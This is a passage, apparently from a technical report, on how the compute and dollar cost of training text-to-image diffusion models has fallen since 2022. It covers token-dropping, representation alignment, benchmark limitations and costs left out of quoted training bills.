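Krause and colleagues tested TREAD on ImageNet, where the model receives a category such as "goldfish" rather than a caption. On a 675-million-parameter model, training speed rose from 1.86 to 3.03 steps a second, and FID (lower is better) after 400,000 steps fell from 19.5 to 7.4. They put the combined saving at 14-fold at that point, and at 37-fold compared with the standard model's full run of 7 million steps.

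Both figures come from pictures generated without guidance. Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Most people use it because the pictures look much better. With guidance, the standard model reached an FID of 2.27 after 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), and the TREAD model reached 2.09 after 740, 60 of them without skipping. At the measured speeds, TREAD needed about a third of the computing time for a slightly better score, which is a useful saving but far less than 37-fold.

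When 75% of the tokens skipped the middle blocks, the results were worse than with no skipping at all. Park, Haji-Ali and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT*, found a way to drop that many:

1. The first two blocks process all the tokens.
2. The training program keeps one token from each group of four neighbours, and the middle blocks process only those.
3. Placeholders fill the gaps, and a small layer combines the result with the full set of tokens from the first two blocks.
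4. The last two blocks process everything again.

The last part of training uses all the tokens. In a small model, FID improved steadily from 54.1 with no tokens dropped to 27.5 with 75% dropped, then worsened to 50.2 at 87.5%.

Park and colleagues report that SPRINT trains with 9.8 times less compute than the original version of their baseline, a standard ImageNet model called SiT. But their improved SiT without SPRINT matched the original with 3.5 times less compute, so SPRINT contributed a factor of 2.8. They also ran several methods on the improved SiT for a million steps each. The FIDs below were measured with guidance.

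| Method | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Improved SiT, all tokens | 61.2 | 2.36 |
| Low resolution first | 25.8 | 2.95 |
| MicroDiT's deferred masking | 37.5 | 2.53 |
| TREAD | 34.5 | 2.82 |
| SPRINT | 31.5 | 2.29 |

Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than its rivals, so SPRINT's lead may be smaller when others test it. Rodrigo González and colleagues used SPRINT at 512 pixels. By their formula, training should have been 2.11 times faster, but they measured a speedup of 1.67 times because FLOP counts don't include the time spent moving data. Their GenEval score fell to 48% while they were dropping tokens and recovered to 61% after the full-token stages, which took 62 of the run's 149 hours.

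### Low resolution first

A model can learn what objects look like and how to arrange them by training on small images that lack fine detail. MicroDiT used 256-pixel images for 84% of the image views in its training, which took 57% of its compute. Each masked training step at 512 pixels took about four times as much compute as one at 256, which matches the fourfold increase in tokens.

In Park and colleagues' comparison, starting at 128 pixels and finishing at 256 saved the most compute but gave the worst FID. Longer training at the higher resolution can recover some of the lost quality, but it uses some of the saved compute. Asuka-FM, i1 and SeFi-Image (a model with up to 5 billion parameters) all started at 256 pixels.

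### Borrowing from a pretrained vision model

A denoiser has to learn what a dog is before it can draw one well, and learning this from noisy images is slow. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, give it help from DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained to recognise the content of images. Their method, REPA, shows DINOv2 the clean image while the denoiser works on the noisy one. It then adds a second term to the training objective:

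L = L_denoise − λ × average over patches of sim(y, h)

Here y is DINOv2's description of a patch, h is the denoiser's description after a small conversion layer, sim measures their similarity, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The denoiser's early blocks learn to recognise content, so the later blocks can model detail.

With REPA, Yu and colleagues needed under 400,000 training steps to match a SiT model trained for 7 million, a reported speed-up of over 17.5 times. This figure, like TREAD's 37, is for images generated without guidance. With guidance, by Park and colleagues' accounting, REPA reached an FID of 1.80 using 42% less compute than SiT needed to reach 2.06. REPA's extra vision model also slows each step. Photoroom's training speed fell by 7% with DINOv2 and 12% with its successor, DINOv3.

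REPA also stops helping later in training. It keeps the denoiser's features close to DINOv2's, which capture what an image contains but not its fine texture, and this eventually limits the denoiser. Photoroom got sharper textures after it turned REPA off at around 200,000 steps.

Other developers build this knowledge into the autoencoder so that the latents are easier to learn, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX.2.

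Semantic-first diffusion, the method behind *SeFi-Image* (2026), splits each image into two latents. One is a compact summary of the content, made from DINOv2's output, and the other holds the texture. The denoiser works on both, but the content always has a little less noise than the texture, so the model settles the layout slightly before the detail. *SeFi-Image* also uses REPA. The method needs an extra autoencoder for the content latent, which took 48 hours to train on eight GPUs.

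### Captions and Muon

Photoroom also tested long captions, which don't change the compute needed per training step. They describe the objects, lighting, materials and layout, so they leave less of the image unspecified. Photoroom used them as standard, and replacing them with one-line captions doubled its model's FID (lower is better). Because people often type short prompts, Photoroom suggests finishing training on a mixture of long and short captions. SeFi-Image trained on four long captions for every short one.

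Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

Each row below except the first shows the effect of one change to the same model, measured after 100,000 training steps at 256 pixels. CMMD is a newer metric related to FID, and lower is better for both. Photoroom finds that CMMD often follows visible quality more closely than FID.

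| Change | FID | CMMD | Batches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.20 | 0.41 | 3.95 |
| REPA with DINOv3 | 14.64 | 0.35 | 3.46 |
| FLUX.2 autoencoder | 12.07 | 0.09 | 1.79 |
| Autoencoder trained with REPA | 12.08 | 0.26 | 3.39 |
| TREAD | 21.61 | 0.55 | 4.11 |
| SPRINT | 22.56 | 0.72 | 4.20 |
| Short captions | 36.84 | 0.98 | 3.95 |
| Muon | 15.55 | 0.36 | – |

These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. A better score after the same number of steps saves compute only if the developer can stop training earlier, and the table doesn't give the number of steps each version would need to reach a fixed FID. Mistakes can also worsen results by as much as these techniques improve them. Photoroom found that it had been storing the weights at too low a precision, which worsened FID from 18.20 to 21.87, a bigger change than Muon's improvement.

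### Photoroom's 24-hour run

In March 2026 Photoroom combined the techniques it liked best in one run, which it described in Hugging Face's *PRX Part 3* (2026). It used 32 H200s for 24 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour that comes to $1,536, though at Sarı's median H200 price for November 2026 it would be about $3,540. The recipe was:

- **Pixels with 32-pixel patches.** The model predicted clean images directly, with no autoencoder. A 512-pixel image gave only 256 tokens, as many as a 256-pixel image gives in latent space, so Photoroom skipped the usual 256-pixel stage.
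- **Perceptual losses.** Two extra terms compared the predicted picture with the real one as vision networks represent them, one for low-level appearance and one for content. This is easy only when the model produces pixels.
- **TREAD.** Half the tokens skipped the blocks from the second to the second-last. SPRINT would have left 64 tokens in the middle blocks instead of 128, but Photoroom judged the extra saving too small to justify the complexity.
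- **REPA with DINOv3.** Photoroom applied it at the eighth block, only to tokens that had not skipped that block, and turned it off for the final stage.
- **Muon.** It updated the weight matrices, and Adam updated everything else.
- **Generated training images.** All three datasets were synthetic and public.

Photoroom's training run took 100,000 steps with batches of 1,024 images at 512 pixels, then 20,000 steps with batches of 512 images at 1,024 pixels. The model saw about 113 million images in total, counting repeats, which is a sixth as many as MicroDiT saw. Models trained with TREAD respond poorly to ordinary guidance, so Photoroom guided its model by comparing the full network's prediction with one in which half the tokens skipped some blocks.

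Photoroom calls the model "clearly usable" and says it follows prompts well, but reports texture glitches, occasional odd anatomy and unreliable results on very hard prompts. It attributes these flaws to too little training and too narrow a range of images rather than to the recipe. That is plausible given the number of views, but only a longer run would confirm it.

### Which savings multiply

Many of the savings from these techniques overlap, so combining them saves less than multiplying their individual figures would suggest, even when one reduces the compute per step and another reduces the number of steps. The headline savings for TREAD (37-fold), REPA (17.5-fold) and SPRINT (9.8-fold) multiply to more than 6,000-fold, which nobody has come close to achieving. All three are measured against much the same baseline, a standard ImageNet model trained for 7 million steps. That model learns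 so slowly that almost any improvement removes the same wasted steps.

Krause and colleagues tested TREAD and REPA separately and together on a model with 130 million parameters. After 400,000 steps the standard model had an FID of 43.5. REPA alone brought it to 34.6, TREAD alone to 21.3, and the two together to 20.1. REPA therefore improved FID by almost nine points alone but by little more than one when added to TREAD. Both seem to push the early blocks towards more useful descriptions of the image, which would explain the overlap.

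Park and colleagues trained the improved SiT with REPA for 200 epochs and got an FID of 1.93. Adding SPRINT cut the compute by 29% and improved the FID slightly, to 1.87.

Dropping tokens helps less when small images or large patches have already reduced the token count. On Photoroom's 256-pixel latents, which have 256 tokens, TREAD sped up training by 4% and SPRINT by 6%, but both made the pictures worse. On 1,024-pixel images with 32-pixel patches, which have 1,024 tokens, TREAD sped up training by 23% and SPRINT by 42%, and both improved FID.

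Some choices cannot be combined. A model trained on pixels cannot use the FLUX.2 autoencoder, which gave Photoroom its best scores but ran at less than half the speed. Muon probably combines well with the other techniques, because it changes only how the weights are updated, but Photoroom tested it by itself.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these results come from models with under a billion parameters trained on ImageNet, and some savings shrink when the model has to follow captions. Photoroom found that REPA's net speed-up was smaller than on ImageNet. Contrastive flow matching, which trains the model to keep images with different prompts apart, cut training steps up to ninefold in its inventors' tests but made FID slightly worse in Photoroom's.

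The savings do not seem to shrink as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. Krause and colleagues tested TREAD on models from 33 million to 675 million parameters, and it reduced FID by 31% in the smallest and 62% in the largest. The gain depends on where the skipped section starts and ends, though. Scaling both points in proportion to the larger model's depth barely improved FID, from 19.5 to 18.8. Keeping the start at the same block and the end at the same distance from the last block lowered FID to 7.4.

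The SeFi team trained models of 0.5, 2 and 4 billion parameters with and without semantic-first diffusion, on 50 million captioned images at 256 pixels. The method helped at every size, and the 2-billion model trained with it beat the 4-billion model trained without it on GenEval and DPG-Bench. This is the best evidence that such savings carry over to larger text-to-image models, but Alibaba's Qwen-Image, at 20 billion parameters, is five times the size of the largest model tested.

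## What training runs of comparable quality have cost since 2022

Stability AI reported using about 200,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. In autumn 2026, four researchers in Spain and Denmark trained a small model that beats it on the GenEval benchmark, using one gaming card for 161 hours at a cost of $53. Judging by these runs and the ones between them, the compute needed to match Stable Diffusion 2 on benchmarks has fallen about fivefold a year. That estimate is rough, and the cheapest models score higher on benchmarks than the quality of their images warrants.

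### Converting hours to a common price

Developers price their runs at very different hourly rates, and some published costs do not match the stated rates. Rodrigo González and colleagues give a rate of $1.50 an hour for the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, but they list 1,152 H800-hours for a model called PixelGen-XXL as $2,880 instead of $1,728. They also list two runs of 576 H100-hours at $2,016 each, although their rate of $2.89 an hour gives $1,665.

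The table below therefore converts chip-hours to H100-hours and prices them at $3 each, close to the H100's implied rent of $2.95 in late November 2026. The H800 and H200 do as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so their hours count in full. An hour on an A100, or its Chinese version, the A800, counts as 0.4 H100-hours, because the MicroDiT team measured a 2.5-fold speed-up from the A100 to the H100. The other chips count in proportion to their rated speed, at 0.46 for Google's TPU v5p, 0.21 for the RTX 5090 and 0.17 for the RTX 4090.

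Nvidia's headline speed for the RTX 4090 gaming card, 330 trillion FLOP per second, applies only when the card adds up its results in 16-bit arithmetic. Training normally adds them up in 32-bit arithmetic, which is more accurate but halves the speed to 165 trillion. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a language model trained on RTX 5090s, notes the same limit on the 5090 and lists that card's speed as 209.5 trillion. At November 2026 list prices, the 4090 is about a quarter cheaper per FLOP than the H100 at the lower speed, compared with almost two-thirds cheaper at the headline speed.

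| Model | Date | Chip-hours | Cost as reported | H100-hours | Cost at $3 | GenEval (%) | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 150,000 A100 | $600,000 | 60,000 | $180,000 | 43 | 63 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Nov 2022 | 200,000 A100 | – | 80,000 | $240,000 | 50 | – |
| MosaicML's remake | 2023 | 23,850 A100 | $47,700 | 9,540 | $28,600 | – | – |
| Würstchen | 2023 | 24,600 A100 | – | 9,840 | $29,500 | – | – |
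| PixArt-α | 2023 | about 17,000 A100 | $26,000–28,400 | 6,800 | $20,400 | 48 | 71 |
| MicroDiT | July 2024 | 500 H100 | $1,890 | 500 | $1,500 | 46 | – |
| HDM | Sept 2025 | 1,540 RTX 5090 | $535–620 | 326 | $980 | – | – |
| Z-Image | Nov 2025 | 314,000 H800 | under $630,000 | 314,000 | $942,000 | 84 | 88.1 |
| Photoroom's run | March 2026 | 768 H200 | $1,536 | 768 | $2,300 | – | – |
| i1 | June 2026 | about 45,300 TPU v5p | – | 21,000 | $63,000 | 84 | 86.7 |
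| Boogu-Image-0.1 | July 2026 | – | about $400,000 | – | – | 85 | – |
| SeFi-Image (5 billion) | 2026 | 125,000 A800 | – | 50,000 | $150,000 | – | – |
| Asuka-FM | Autumn 2026 | 161 RTX 4090 | $53 | 27 | $81 | 61 | 78.5 |

The GenEval score for Stable Diffusion 2 is for version 2.1, a small update. The $3 column is meant for comparing amounts of compute, and a group may well pay less than it shows. For example, training HDM and Asuka-FM on rented gaming cards cost less than the equivalent H100-hours would.

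### Stable Diffusion and its remakes

The $600,000 for the first Stable Diffusion comes from Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, who priced its 150,000 A100-hours at $4 each. MosaicML, a start-up that sold training software and now belongs to Databricks, showed in 2023 how much of such a bill was avoidable. Patel and colleagues retrained the base version of Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch for $47,700, which they put at an eighth of the cost implied by Stability AI's own figures. They kept the architecture and the number of image views, so the saving came from engineering:

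- They fixed a bug that made their fast attention code waste memory. Each GPU could then process 8 images at a time, up from 4.
- They ran the autoencoder and text encoder once over the whole dataset and stored the results. The training schedule used each image seven times, so this avoided six repeats.
- They used lower precision in the layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network. Together with the stored latents, this freed enough memory to go from 8 images at a time to 16.
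- They divided the job of updating the weights among the GPUs. Without this, the update becomes a bottleneck at 128 GPUs or more.
- Stable Diffusion 2 keeps a running average of its weights, which is slow to update. They computed it only for the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps, because the earlier weights would have contributed less than 1% of the result.

On 128 GPUs, these changes made training 2.71 times faster than in the team's first version. The $47,700 was the cost of an actual run, while the team's later figure of 21,000 A100-hours and under $42,000 is an estimate based on measured speed. The estimate leaves out time for evaluation and for restarts after hardware failures, which accounts for most or all of the $6,000 difference.

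Würstchen and PixArt-α reached similar costs in the same year by changing the model. Würstchen trained on a far more compressed latent than Stable Diffusion's. PixArt-α, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from a group centred on Huawei, trained first on a labelled image dataset and then on images with long, detailed captions. By the end of 2023, at least three groups had each trained a model of roughly Stable Diffusion's quality with the equivalent of 7,000 to 10,000 H100-hours.

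### Training on gaming cards

The first widely noticed run on gaming cards was the Home-made Diffusion Model (HDM). *Home-made Diffusion Model from Scratch to Hatch* (Yeh, 2025) describes training a 343-million-parameter denoiser on four RTX 5090s for 385 hours. Training started at 256 pixels and moved through 512 and 768 to 1,024, for a total of about 207 million image views. Every stage except the last used TREAD, which lets half the tokens skip the middle blocks.

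The run would have cost $535 to $620 on the rental site Vast.ai in 2025, or $477 at the 2026 price of $0.31 an hour that *Puro-2B* gives for an RTX 5090. Yeh owned the cards and estimates that a complete four-card machine costs $8,000 to $10,000, about as much as renting for 15 such runs. Yeh's figure for electricity, 125 kilowatt-hours, looks much too low. It implies about 80 watts per card, but the RTX 5090 draws up to 575, and four cards at full power for 385 hours would use nearly 900 kilowatt-hours.

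HDM is hard to compare with the other models because Yeh trained it mainly on anime-style illustrations from the site Danbooru and reports example pictures but no GenEval or DPG-Bench scores. A model that draws one kind of picture has less to learn, and training on a narrow enough subject costs almost nothing. In *MiniDog*, Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a 22-million-parameter model on 26,000 photographs of 20 dog breeds. Pretraining took 55 minutes on four RTX 3090s, an older gaming card, and fine-tuning took another 15. They offer it as teaching material and say it is not a general image model.

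Asuka-FM, the $53 model, does take on general prompts. Rodrigo González and colleagues trained its 206 million parameters on 625,000 images, 125,000 from each of five public collections. The network saw each image about 135 times, or 84 million views in all. The run had these stages:

| Stage | Hours on one RTX 4090 | Cost at $0.33 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images into latents | 12.2 | $4.03 |
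| 256 pixels, 75% of tokens dropped | 47 | $15.51 |
| 256 pixels, all tokens | 21 | $6.93 |
| 512 pixels, 75% of tokens dropped | 40 | $13.20 |
| 512 pixels, all tokens | 41 | $13.53 |

After the two 256-pixel stages, Asuka-FM scored 59% on GenEval and 79.0 on DPG-Bench. The second half of the run, another 81 hours at 512 pixels, doubled the width and height of the images but raised GenEval by only two points and lowered DPG-Bench to 78.5. The team reports that much larger models remain better at crowded scenes and rare subjects, and that Asuka-FM often fails to write phrases of several words.

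### Six-figure runs

A few groups have tried to match the best open-weight models and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that the whole workflow for a 6-billion-parameter model took 314,000 H800-hours and cost under $630,000, or about $2 an hour. That includes fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a faster version that needs fewer steps per picture. At $3 an hour, the same workflow would cost $942,000.

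*SeFi-Image* reports that a 5-billion-parameter model trained for 125,000 A800-hours matched or beat Z-Image on several benchmarks. The paper puts this at 10–20% of Z-Image's compute. The raw hours are 40% of Z-Image's, but an A800 is much slower than the H800s used for Z-Image, and counting each A800-hour as 0.4 H800-hours gives 16%. The code and weights are public, but the main training set was 450 million in-house images, so another group would need its own images to repeat the run.

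*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), from a Huawei laboratory in Hong Kong and several universities, gives a "theoretical" cost of about $400,000 for a denoiser with 10 billion parameters. The team trained it on 209 million different images. About 22 million came from a hand-planned selection that favored difficult subjects such as posters and lettering, and the team says the model was clearly better with this selection than with 187 million open-source images alone.

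### i1

The Princeton model i1 is the most useful of these models for a small group because it is fully open. Zeng and colleagues trained it only on public images, 163 million of them at the first resolution. The images came from eleven datasets: six of real photographs, three of pictures from other image generators and two of rendered text. Training drew equally from each dataset, regardless of size.

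The final run took 708 hours on a cluster that Google calls TPU v5p-128. Google names v5p clusters by the number of processor cores, and each chip has two, so the cluster had 64 chips and the run took about 45,300 chip-hours. At $4.20 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $190,000. Rodrigo González and colleagues use the same rate but price the run at about $380,000, because they multiply the hours by 128 and get about 90,600 TPU hours. The table's $63,000 is lower because it prices the TPU by its rated speed, using the rental price of an H100.

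The experiments before the final run cost about 30 times as much as the run itself, or nearly $2 million when counted the same way at $3 per H100-hour. Zeng and colleagues ran over 300 of them, using more than 700,000 chip-hours on the v6e, a newer TPU with about twice the v5p's rated speed. Each experiment changed one thing in a standard model and trained it for 500,000 steps, which took roughly 2,000 chip-hours. A group that copies the recipe can skip most of these experiments, because the team was studying which choices matter as well as building one model.

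Several findings make training simpler. One good text encoder did as well as several when paired with a larger adapter, the network that passes the encoder's output to the denoiser. The denoiser did not need the noise level as an input. Adding connections from early blocks to late ones, an older idea that few recent models use, helped. Training on 4.4 million different images instead of about 88 million, and repeating them more often, lowered the DPG-Bench score from 85.6 to 84.7.

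The table compares i1 with three larger open-weight models, using figures from Zeng and colleagues, shown as percentages. PRISM-Bench tests prompt-following and visual appeal, while CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench test how accurately a model writes text inside a picture.

| Model | Parameters | GenEval | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench | CVTG-2K | LongText-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 12 billion | 66 | 83.8 | 65.1 | 49.7 | 60.7 |
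| Z-Image | 6 billion | 84 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 87 | 88.3 | 73.9 | 82.9 | 94.3 |
| i1 | 3 billion | 84 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 85.3 | 92.2 |

i1 beats FLUX.1 dev, a popular 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, on all of these tests and comes close to the other two models. It also leads the best earlier fully open model by 29.5 points on average. Almost 26 of those points come from the two text-writing tests, where the older model did very badly. Much of i1's text-writing skill came from the 512-pixel stage, which raised its LongText-Bench score from 75% to 92%. The last stage, at 1,024 pixels, took a fifth of the training hours and barely changed the scores.

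The team admits that i1's pictures still look worse than Qwen-Image's. The team evaluated i1 mainly with automated tests of how well it follows prompts, and did not ask people which pictures they preferred.

### What the benchmark scores miss

The scores can overstate or understate a model's quality, and flaws in the scores benefit the cheap models most. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, a version of BLIP3o-NEXT trained with GenEval-style tasks as the reward has the highest GenEval score, 90%. The same model scores 11% on LongText-Bench, where Qwen-Image scores 94%.

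Fine-tuning on BLIP3o-60K, whose prompts follow GenEval's patterns, has a similar effect on small academic models. Rodrigo González and colleagues list Looped-DiT, which has 260 million parameters and took 576 H100-hours to train, at 87% on GenEval and 87.0 on DPG-Bench. It beats FLUX.1 dev on both tests at about a fiftieth of the size, but this reflects the tests more than the quality of its images. González and colleagues did not tune Asuka-FM this way, so its 61% is a fairer result than many higher scores.

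Asuka-FM's lead over SDXL is probably smaller than it looks. The comparison gives SDXL 41% on GenEval and 72.4 on DPG-Bench. That GenEval score is lower than Stable Diffusion 2.1's, and other papers usually give SDXL about 55%. SDXL also generates images 1,024 pixels wide, with four times the area of Asuka-FM's, and nobody has published a blind vote comparing the two models.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* compares six recent models' GenEval and DPG-Bench scores with their ratings from human votes. Voters rated OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 highest, but it ranked in the middle on both benchmarks. The team saw a similar mismatch with its own model. An experimental version scored 92% on GenEval, while the released version, which the team considers better, scored 85%. The team attributes the mismatch to benchmark prompts unlike those people type, scores bunched near the maximum, and test material that has leaked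 into training data.

The team also tried two replacements. It built its own copy of the Arena voting site with 1,200 prompts and collected over 4,000 blind votes on nine models. Models that were also on the public site ranked in the same order there. It also used Qwen-Image-Bench, which came out after the team had finished designing its model. On that test's English prompts, GPT-Image-2 scored 65.2, Boogu-Image 51.0 and the original Qwen-Image 48.5. Boogu-Image reached 53.7 when a language model rewrote the prompts first. Unlike GenEval and DPG-Bench, this test still shows a wide gap between the leader and the open models.

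The largest gap in the older benchmarks is probably breadth of knowledge. GenEval asks for common objects such as dogs, benches and cups, which appear in any large image collection. To see how a model learns something rare, the Boogu team mixed 170 photographs of a volunteer into 12.6 million other images and repeated the photographs. The model needed about 4,500 views with captions in the same language as the prompt to draw a recognisable likeness, compared with about 300 views for a Chinese character.

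Asuka-FM's training run had 84 million image views. At 4,500 views each, that would be enough for about 19,000 individual people or landmarks if each picture showed one and the run taught nothing else. A model can therefore match Stable Diffusion 2 on GenEval and still be able to depict far fewer people, places and artistic styles. This is also a reason to be careful with the i1 team's finding that 4.4 million images do nearly as well as 88 million, since scores on the benchmarks it used would hardly change if rare subjects were missing.

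### How fast the cost of a given quality has fallen

The compute needed for similar quality falls by a factor of (H₁ / H₂)^(1/t) per year, where H₁ and H₂ are the H100-hours of an earlier and a later run and t is the number of years between them. The table uses Stable Diffusion 2's GenEval score of about 50% as the fixed quality level.

| Earlier run | Later run | Total fall | Years | Fall per year |
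|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (80,000 hours) | MicroDiT (500) | 160-fold | 1.7 | about 20-fold |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (80,000) | Asuka-FM (27) | 3,000-fold | 3.9 | about 8-fold |
| MosaicML's remake (9,540) | Asuka-FM (27) | 350-fold | 3.5 | about 5-fold |
| MicroDiT (500) | Asuka-FM (27) | 19-fold | 2.25 | about 4-fold |

The fivefold fall in cost from MosaicML's remake to Asuka-FM is the most reasonable single estimate. It excludes the waste in Stability AI's original run, which good engineering had removed within months, and it covers the longest period after that. MicroDiT fell slightly short of the fixed quality level, at 46%, and Asuka-FM passed it comfortably, so the fall in cost between those two is somewhat larger than the table shows.

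The fall is much smaller when measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) instead of hours. MicroDiT's team put its run at 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Rodrigo González and colleagues put theirs at 5.6 to 6.6 × 10¹⁹. That is a five- or sixfold fall in two and a quarter years, or a little over twofold a year. The two counts may follow different conventions, but part of the gap between the fall in hours and the fall in FLOP is real. Asuka-FM's training ran its RTX 4090 at about three-quarters of its rated speed, while MicroDiT's hours and FLOP imply about a fifth for the H100. The newer run therefore saved hours partly by using its chip more fully.

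The estimates run from a little over twofold to about 20-fold a year. The 20-fold estimate covers the shortest period, in which removing the waste in Stability AI's run counted most, so twofold to eightfold is a more sensible range. Even the lower end assumes that equal GenEval scores mean equal quality, which is doubtful for the reasons above. It also leaves out the cost of the materials. Three of Asuka-FM's five image collections contain pictures that stronger generators made or edited, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote its captions, and its autoencoder came from Black Forest Labs. Stable Diffusion 2, by contrast, learned mostly from photographs and captions found on the web. A larger company had already spent some of the compute that Asuka-FM saved.

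Dollar costs have fallen slightly faster, because gaming cards are cheap to rent. They dropped from MosaicML's $47,700 to Asuka-FM's $53 in about three and a half years, which is 900-fold overall, or sevenfold a year. At the median list price for an RTX 4090 in November 2026, $0.48 an hour, Asuka-FM would have cost $77 and the yearly drop would be just over sixfold.

The evidence for other quality levels is weaker. Asuka-FM shows that training on one gaming card can now reach SDXL's DPG-Bench score, but Stability AI did not publish SDXL's training hours, so the reduction in compute can't be calculated. Rodrigo González and colleagues list more than 100,000 H100-hours for FLUX.1 dev and more than 50,000 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but they cite no source for either number, so both are best read as guesses.

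Z-Image's published compute total gives a baseline for models of its quality. Within about a year, SeFi-Image reported similar scores with a sixth of the compute, and i1 came close on most tests with a fifteenth, though its pictures were worse. Two comparisons over such a short time are not enough to estimate a yearly rate of decline. The comparison with i1 is also uneven, because Z-Image's total includes work after the main training run while i1's covers only the main run.

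The cost of training small models to Stable Diffusion 2's level will probably fall more slowly from now on. Much of the early saving came from engineering that kept chips closer to their rated speed, and a run that already reaches three-quarters of that speed can get at most a third faster this way. Further savings will have to come from reducing the arithmetic needed, which fell by only about half per year between MicroDiT and Asuka-FM.

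## Costs that a quoted training bill leaves out

The $1,890 quoted for MicroDiT covers only about 500 hours of H100 time. It excludes the cost of preparing the images, trying out ideas, testing the model and paying the people who built it. For a model this cheap, these extras can come to many times the quoted bill. A small group avoids much of that expense by using captions, components and datasets that companies have already paid for.

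### Experiments and failed runs

Developers train many models that they never release, including small tests of one idea and large runs that fail. In one series of tests for MicroDiT, Sehwag and colleagues list about 20 small models. Those with a stated time took around three and a half hours each. If they all took that long, the series used about 70 GPU-hours with one chip per test, or 560 with all eight chips in the group's machine. The higher figure would be more GPU-hours than the final run used.

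In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated from a handful of language models that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Training smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the compute of the main run. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total at about double the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model that an international research collaboration trained on a public grant, the final run used 37% of the project's energy.

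Newer estimates of these omitted costs are higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three AI companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of their final training runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax, so total spending was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate of $18 million for one video generator, Hailuo 02, and falls to 12.2% without it.

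These ratios cover a company's whole research budget, including basic research and models it never released, so they overstate what one model needs. A small group that copies a published recipe needs far fewer experiments, but one that develops its own may use far more compute, as the i1 team did with its 700,000 TPU-hours of experiments.

### Captioning 100 million images

To get the detailed captions that help image models learn, developers often have a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images and writes text, caption the training images again. The time this takes is:

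**GPU-hours = number of images ÷ (images per second per GPU × 3,600)**

*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 100 million images captioned with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. In tests on one H100, the model wrote 56 short or 49 medium-length captions a second. At 50 a second, captioning 100 million images should take 556 H100-hours, or about $1,670 at $3 an hour. The real job took about 1,500 H100-hours, or $4,500. The 9% of images that got long captions probably explain part of the gap, and large jobs rarely run at test speed throughout.

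The group then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on these images for 40 hours on eight H100s. Those 320 GPU-hours cost $960, so captioning cost almost five times as much as training. The run was short, though, because the model saw each image only once, at 256 pixels. About five passes would have cost as much as the captioning.

Captioning the training images adds proportionally less compute for larger models. At about 67,000 images per H100-hour, captioning i1's 163 million images would have taken about 2,400 H100-hours, or 12% of the compute used in its final training run. Captioning MicroDiT's 37 million images would have taken 555 H100-hours, more than its whole training run.

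Two other projects report similar figures. *LAION-BVD* (2026) describes an open video dataset whose developers captioned 300 million frames and trained several small CLIP models, which match images with text. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) covers a set of 515 million captions. In the table, one A100-hour equals 0.4 H100-hours, as before.

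| Project | Captioning time | H100-hours per 100 million captions | Cost per 100 million at $3 | Training time in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIC | 1,500 H100-hours | 1,500 | $4,500 | 320 |
| LAION-BVD | 12,200 A100-hours | 1,630 | $4,900 | 875 |
| Matched-Budget Audit | 12,700 H200-hours | 2,470 | $7,400 | – |

A larger captioner costs more and may not write much better captions. In Chandrasegaran and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL's 30-billion-parameter version scored 1.73 out of 2 for overall quality, and the 4-billion version scored 1.68. Zeng and colleagues used the larger version for i1 and gave every image a long caption, so their captions probably cost more than the estimate above.

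### Latents, embeddings and storage

MicroDiT's bill leaves out the cost of computing the latents (the encoded images) and the text embeddings (vectors made from the captions). Sehwag and colleagues call this a "one-time cost that amortizes over multiple training runs". Asuka-FM's $53 bill includes encoding the images.

Text embeddings take little computing. With CLIP, the type of text encoder MicroDiT used, one H100 embeds a million captions in 3 minutes 20 seconds, or all 37 million in about two hours. T5, a larger encoder that helps a model render text in its images, takes 33 minutes per million, or about 20 hours in all.

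Storing T5 embeddings for MicroDiT's captions would take 36.4 terabytes, compared with about 5.8 for CLIP embeddings. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies charge for ordinary storage, 36.4 terabytes costs about $730 a month. Training needs faster disks, which cost more. Downloading the 12.9 terabytes of GPIC images and captions would take 29 hours over a one-gigabit connection.

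Many public image collections are only lists of links, and links stop working. When Sehwag and colleagues downloaded images from one such list, about 40% of the downloads failed. GPIC avoids this problem because its developers host the images themselves.

### Testing and post-training

Each GPIC benchmark score requires 50,000 generated images. The image model tested in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) takes 1.75 seconds per image on an A100, so one score would take 24 A100-hours, or about 10 H100-hours. A group that scored its model 20 times during training would use almost 200 H100-hours, about 40% as many as MicroDiT's final run. GenEval has only 553 prompts and takes far less compute.

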